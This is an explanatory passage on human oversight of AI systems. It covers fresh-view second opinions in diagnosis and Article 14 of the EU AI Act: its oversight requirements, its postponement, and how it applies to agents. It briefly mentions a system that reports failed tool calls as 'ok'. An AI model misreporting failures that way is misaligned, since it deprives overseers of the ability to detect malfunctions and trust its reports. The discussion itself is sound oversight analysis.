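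An operator who asks a colleague to check a diagnosis should first show them the symptoms and records, let them form their own explanation, and only then compare the two explanations. In Woods's simulated nuclear emergencies, only people with a fresh view corrected the crews' wrong diagnoses, and a colleague who first hears "the provider is down again" no longer has one.

Calling in a second person takes up their time, often at night, and a small team may have nobody to call. Both people can also take less responsibility if each assumes that the other has checked. A sensible compromise is to call someone when the first remedy fails or before any irreversible step. A second AI model is cheaper, but it doesn't bring a fresh view if it starts from the first model's summary.

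### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

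- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

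In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the start of Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category, so the article won't cover many of the operators who face these problems.

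The article sets goals and leaves the means to technical standards and providers. It doesn't prescribe error codes or a failure record, but people would struggle to detect a malfunction in a system that reports failed tool calls as "ok". The requirement to halt in a safe state is more demanding for an agent than for a system that only gives advice. Ending the agent's process is easy, but if the agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database, a safe state may require finishing or reversing the move.
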